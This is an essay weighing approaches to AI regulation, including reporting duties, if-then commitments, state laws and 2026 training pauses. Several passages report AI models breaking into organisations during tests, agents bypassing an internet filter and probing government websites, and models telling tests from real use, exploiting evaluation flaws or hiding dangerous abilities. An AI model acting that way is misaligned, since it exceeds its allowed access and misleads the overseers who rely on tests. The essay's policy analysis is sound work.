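Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules help people understand those risks.

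They propose 15 goals for such rules, which fall roughly into four types.

| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A public institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Documentation | Registration of the most advanced systems; basic facts about each system; the developer's own risk assessment; an independent risk assessment; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
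| Accountability | Access to these documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public; power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors |
| Information from use | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

Nine of the 15 goals concern documentation because companies can have a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in documents that an opposing lawyer might show to a jury. Requiring companies to assess risks removes the advantage of not looking for them.

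A made-up example shows how much more outsiders could learn if developers had to publish their test results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer's test detects a real danger 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the developer has to publish the result, a clean test lowers the probability of danger to about 5%, and a bad one raises it to 100%. If publication is voluntary, the developer will probably hide a bad result, and it may keep half of its clean results private for ordinary commercial reasons. If it does both, an outsider who hears nothing should put the probability at 31%. The outsider has learned a little, but not enough to tell whether the developer is hiding a bad result or keeping a clean one private.

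Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections. One is that the rules would burden developers, to which they answer that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. The other is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen because the evidence persuaded people, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information.

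Their second answer is convincing, but their first is only partly convincing. Registering a system may cost almost nothing, but an independent risk assessment takes time and skilled staff, and small developers have made no such promises. The distinction between rules about process and rules about substance also weakens once a regulator can stop a release because the paperwork is inadequate.

Another problem is that companies can comply without revealing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping a separate one of its own. Independent checks would help, but only if the checkers could see more than the company chose to show them.

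By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. The United States, Britain and Canada had each fully met only one, by setting up a public AI institute.

### Waiting for harm and reacting fast

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who publishes as prof serious argues the opposite, that governments should avoid regulating speculative harms and prepare to react quickly to real ones.

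He worries most that rules adopted for lack of evidence will stop people from experimenting with a technology, so nobody will find out whether the rules were necessary. He also fears that engineers will build a rule's requirements into their systems, making its effects harder to undo than the law itself. And he thinks that rules tend to protect existing companies, since people who would benefit from an undeveloped product have no organisation to speak for them.

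He proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use AI, reports of incidents and near misses, and enough experts to interpret them. It would pass its findings to authorities that could quickly change a system or restrict a particular use.

These objections apply mainly to substantive rules. The observatory would need much of the information that Casper and colleagues' process rules would collect, and it could hardly get reliable reports of near misses if companies were free to withhold them. So someone who wants to wait for evidence of harm before restricting AI should support compulsory reporting now.

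The plan also depends on how fast the authorities can act. Suppose a new kind of fraud has 1,000 victims a month when the observatory notices it, and the number doubles every month. It will reach 4,000 a month if the authorities respond after two months, and 4.1 million a month if they take a year. A government that chooses to wait therefore needs a response ready in advance, like the stored vaccine proposed in 1976.

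Past responses to AI harms have been slow and narrow. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.ai agreed to settle a lawsuit from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used a chatbot heavily before he died by suicide almost two years earlier. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Both responses came after people had been harmed. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, which describes both, proposes starting instead from the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy and safety, so that each new product does not require a new law.

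Even a fast response comes too late for a harm that happens all at once and cannot be undone. Prof serious partly allows for this, since he wants evidence from tests and near misses to trigger action before anyone suffers. He also accepts preventive rules where there is a "credible technical basis" for expecting a failure. A laboratory result showing that a model could help a novice make a virus would presumably count. He therefore disagrees with advocates of precaution less than it first appears, and mostly about harms that nobody can test for.

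### Making society harder to damage

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand a harm and recover from it, to preventing the spread of powerful AI. They think restricting its spread would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

For example, a government worried about AI-assisted hacking could try to keep capable models away from criminals, or it could pay programmers to repair the software that criminals attack. The repairs would also protect people against ordinary hackers, so the money would not be wasted even if AI added little to the danger.

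Resilience helps less against an engineered virus, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Resilience can also require early spending. Hospitals cannot stockpile protective equipment in the week after an outbreak, so a government that relies on resilience still has to act before it has observed the harm.

### Measuring the harms

Burcu Esmer of the Wharton business school and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas propose a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026).

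Standard definitions matter because a raw count of incidents can mislead. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year while the number of AI users doubles, incidents per user have fallen by a quarter. If the reporting rules also changed that year, nobody can tell how the rate changed. Independent verification matters because the companies that hold the data have a stake in the figures.

A government could pay for this system without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. But the system's figures would describe past harms, and they might provide no evidence about a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

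### Deferring a risk on purpose

Google DeepMind decides separately for each risk how long to wait before acting. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The company's researchers accept that severe harms call for precaution, but they think measures based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. They therefore leave some risks until people know how the dangerous abilities arise and can design safeguards more easily.

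Deferring some risks is arguably safe because AI's abilities do not usually make large, sudden jumps when the resources behind them grow steadily, so researchers should see each deferred risk coming. This argument also requires safety research to speed up along with everything else.

The argument for deferring a risk depends on how much warning people get and how long a safeguard takes to build. Suppose researchers can recognise a dangerous ability when it has reached one eighth of the dangerous level, and a safeguard takes a year to build. If the ability doubles every six months, they have three doublings, or 18 months, so they can defer the risk. But if progress speeds up and the ability doubles every three months, they have only nine months and will finish too late, even without a sudden jump. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the pace may accelerate, so their reliance on having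 enough warning is the weakest part of their case. A company that defers a risk should at least publish the sign it is watching for and its estimate of how long the safeguard would take.

### From reports to bans

The measures in this dispute differ greatly in cost and in how easily a government can undo them. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | Evidence it yields | How easily can it be undone? |
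|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A plausible mechanism | Incidents and near misses from real use | Easily |
| Outside testing | A mechanism specific enough to test | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards work | Easily |
| If-then commitment | A warning sign, and a test that detects it | Repeated test results | Easily until the test triggers it |
| Staged release | A reason to think a small group would reveal the harm | Results from real use | Easily, unless the company publishes the weights |
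| Ban on one use | A harm likely and large enough to outweigh the lost benefits, after milder measures | Little about the banned use | In law, yes; the lost benefits are gone |
| Ban on developing advanced AI | The same, for all the benefits it would delay | Little about the systems nobody builds | In law, yes; rivals may have moved ahead |

Outside testing needs access to the models and a lot of computing power. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned that only people with both can do the research that would hold AI companies accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The 2026 safety report describes models that can tell a test from real use and exploit flaws in evaluations.

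An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific precaution if a specific warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that customers could not easily get such help from it. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what should happen if it does.

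Such a commitment can make an expensive measure worthwhile. In the previous section's table, a ban cost 30 and averted 90% of a harm of 100. If the harm has a 10% probability, an immediate ban loses 21 on average. Suppose a test costs 1, catches a real danger 80% of the time, and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. A government that bans only after a positive test will ban 12.5% of the time, at an average cost of 1 + 3.75 = 4.75. It averts an average of 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 in harm, so it gains about 2.5.

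That gain depends on the test. If models learn to hide the dangerous ability and the test catches only 40% of real dangers, the gain drops to about 0.05. The choice of default then becomes important. According to the 2025 safety report, some frameworks trigger precautions when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. When a test is unreliable, developers can release the model under the first kind of framework but not under the second.

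In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient.

Legislators can give any of these measures an expiry date, like the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rule costs 10 a year, the harm it targets has a 20% chance of being real, and everyone learns whether it is real after two years. If an unnecessary rule without an expiry date then lasts another ten years on average, the expected waste over those years is 0.8 × 100 = 80.

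If a rule has an expiry date, legislators may fail to renew it when the country needs it. If they fail half the time, and the country then loses 100 before they restore the rule, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and the expiry date is clearly worthwhile. But if the lapse permits an irreversible harm of 1,000, the expected loss is 100, and the country would be better off without the date. For irreversible harms, a compulsory review that leaves the rule in force would work better.

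Bans yield the least evidence, particularly if the government doesn't explain them. On 12 June 2026, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had to suspend access to the models. The Commerce Department imposed the ban through export controls, citing national security risks, and lifted it within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The ban was easy to reverse, but officials settled the matter in private, so the public learned little about how dangerous the models were or what had made them safe enough to return.

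### Laws that mostly require information

American states have mainly chosen measures from the top of the table. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), adopts the safety report's account of the evidence dilemma.

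In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. No AI catastrophe had occurred between the two decisions. Casper and colleagues' distinction helps explain Newsom's position, because the first bill restricted what companies could release, while SB 53 mostly requires them to provide information.

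New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School also named Illinois, Colorado and Utah as states making rules for AI, on subjects from model safety to chatbots for children. She and the other members of the Broadband Breakfast panel thought early agreement was most likely on transparency and incident reporting.

The EU has gone further. Its AI Act bans a few uses, such as some forms of manipulation, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models and on companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring. But amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement gives regulators more time to learn, but to gain much from it, the EU would have to collect evidence on high-risk uses in the meantime, including from companies that the duties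 do not yet bind.

In the United States, Congress may decide how much states can regulate AI. A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override only state laws on catastrophic risks and the safety of the most advanced models, the main subjects of SB 53. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Different state laws could produce useful evidence by letting researchers compare the results. For example, a rule on hiring software might apply to employers in Colorado but not in Kansas. This kind of comparison works badly for laws on training advanced models, because a company trains one model for the whole country and the harm from a dangerous model would not stay in the state with the weakest law. The case for state laws on advanced models therefore rests more on the fear that Congress will do too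 little than on the evidence those laws would produce.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027, but the market commentator Michael Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the president would still have to sign any bill. The AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni supports regulation but is "terrified" of what politicians will do with a technology they don't understand, especially when they act out of fear. Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* quotes him as saying that the country needs good solutions rather than popular ones. The new expert agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would address part of this worry. It could require safety tests and revise its rules without waiting for Congress.

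### The pauses and delays of 2026

The companies themselves took some of the most expensive steps of 2026, and events prompted most of them.

| Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mostly theory about catastrophic risks |
| Take It Down Act | Harm that had already happened |
| White House order of June 2026 | A stated national security risk |
| OpenAI's training pauses in August and September | Incidents involving its agents |
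| Anthropic's training pause in the summer | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI's halt to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in November | No incident, according to Amodei |

In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It stopped training its most capable models again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents' attempts to probe US government websites over the summer.

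Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations. It then paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and required each reassigned team to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The tests ran the models without their normal safeguards, so the break-ins are weaker evidence about the versions customers use.

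These pauses show one advantage of reacting to an event. The companies knew what had failed, so they could decide what to fix before they resumed. But they chose the conditions themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, which would make the extra time much less valuable.

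On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. This makes it the clearest case of a company delaying on the basis of theory, although the wider argument also drew on events. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei's September essay cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down.

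A six-week delay is a real but limited sacrifice. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies kept going. It also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares went on sale, which counts slightly against the prediction that investors would prevent any slowdown, though they may object more to a longer one.

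In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law with five parts. Developers would assess an advanced model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, rather than waiting until its release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its training as well as its release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. The law would also bar companies from training or using models beyond certain levels of ability unless their safeguards had kept pace.

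This last part is an if-then commitment with legal force. An expert agency would choose the levels, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay doesn't suggest any values. Parekh describes the power to block training as close to "a license to train". Such a power would need much stronger evidence than a reporting duty, and that evidence would have to come from the tests whose reliability the 2026 safety report questions.

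OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on AI's abilities that would rise only as companies proved that their safeguards work, but they name no role for government and no means of enforcement. Without enforcement, a company that broke a limit would gain an advantage over those that kept to it.

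The remaining part of Amodei's plan is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Under his proposed law, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has started with 14 days and calls this an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of models might come between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Anthropic's waiting periods would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

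Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve an open scientific problem. But a waiting period can also serve the more modest purpose of letting evaluators look for faults before a model helps build its successor. Fourteen days might be enough to repeat known tests, though probably not to investigate a surprising result. Anthropic could make its experiment more informative by publishing what evaluators found during each waiting period and how long it took. If evaluators kept finding serious faults in the third or fourth week, that would be direct evidence that 14 days was too short.
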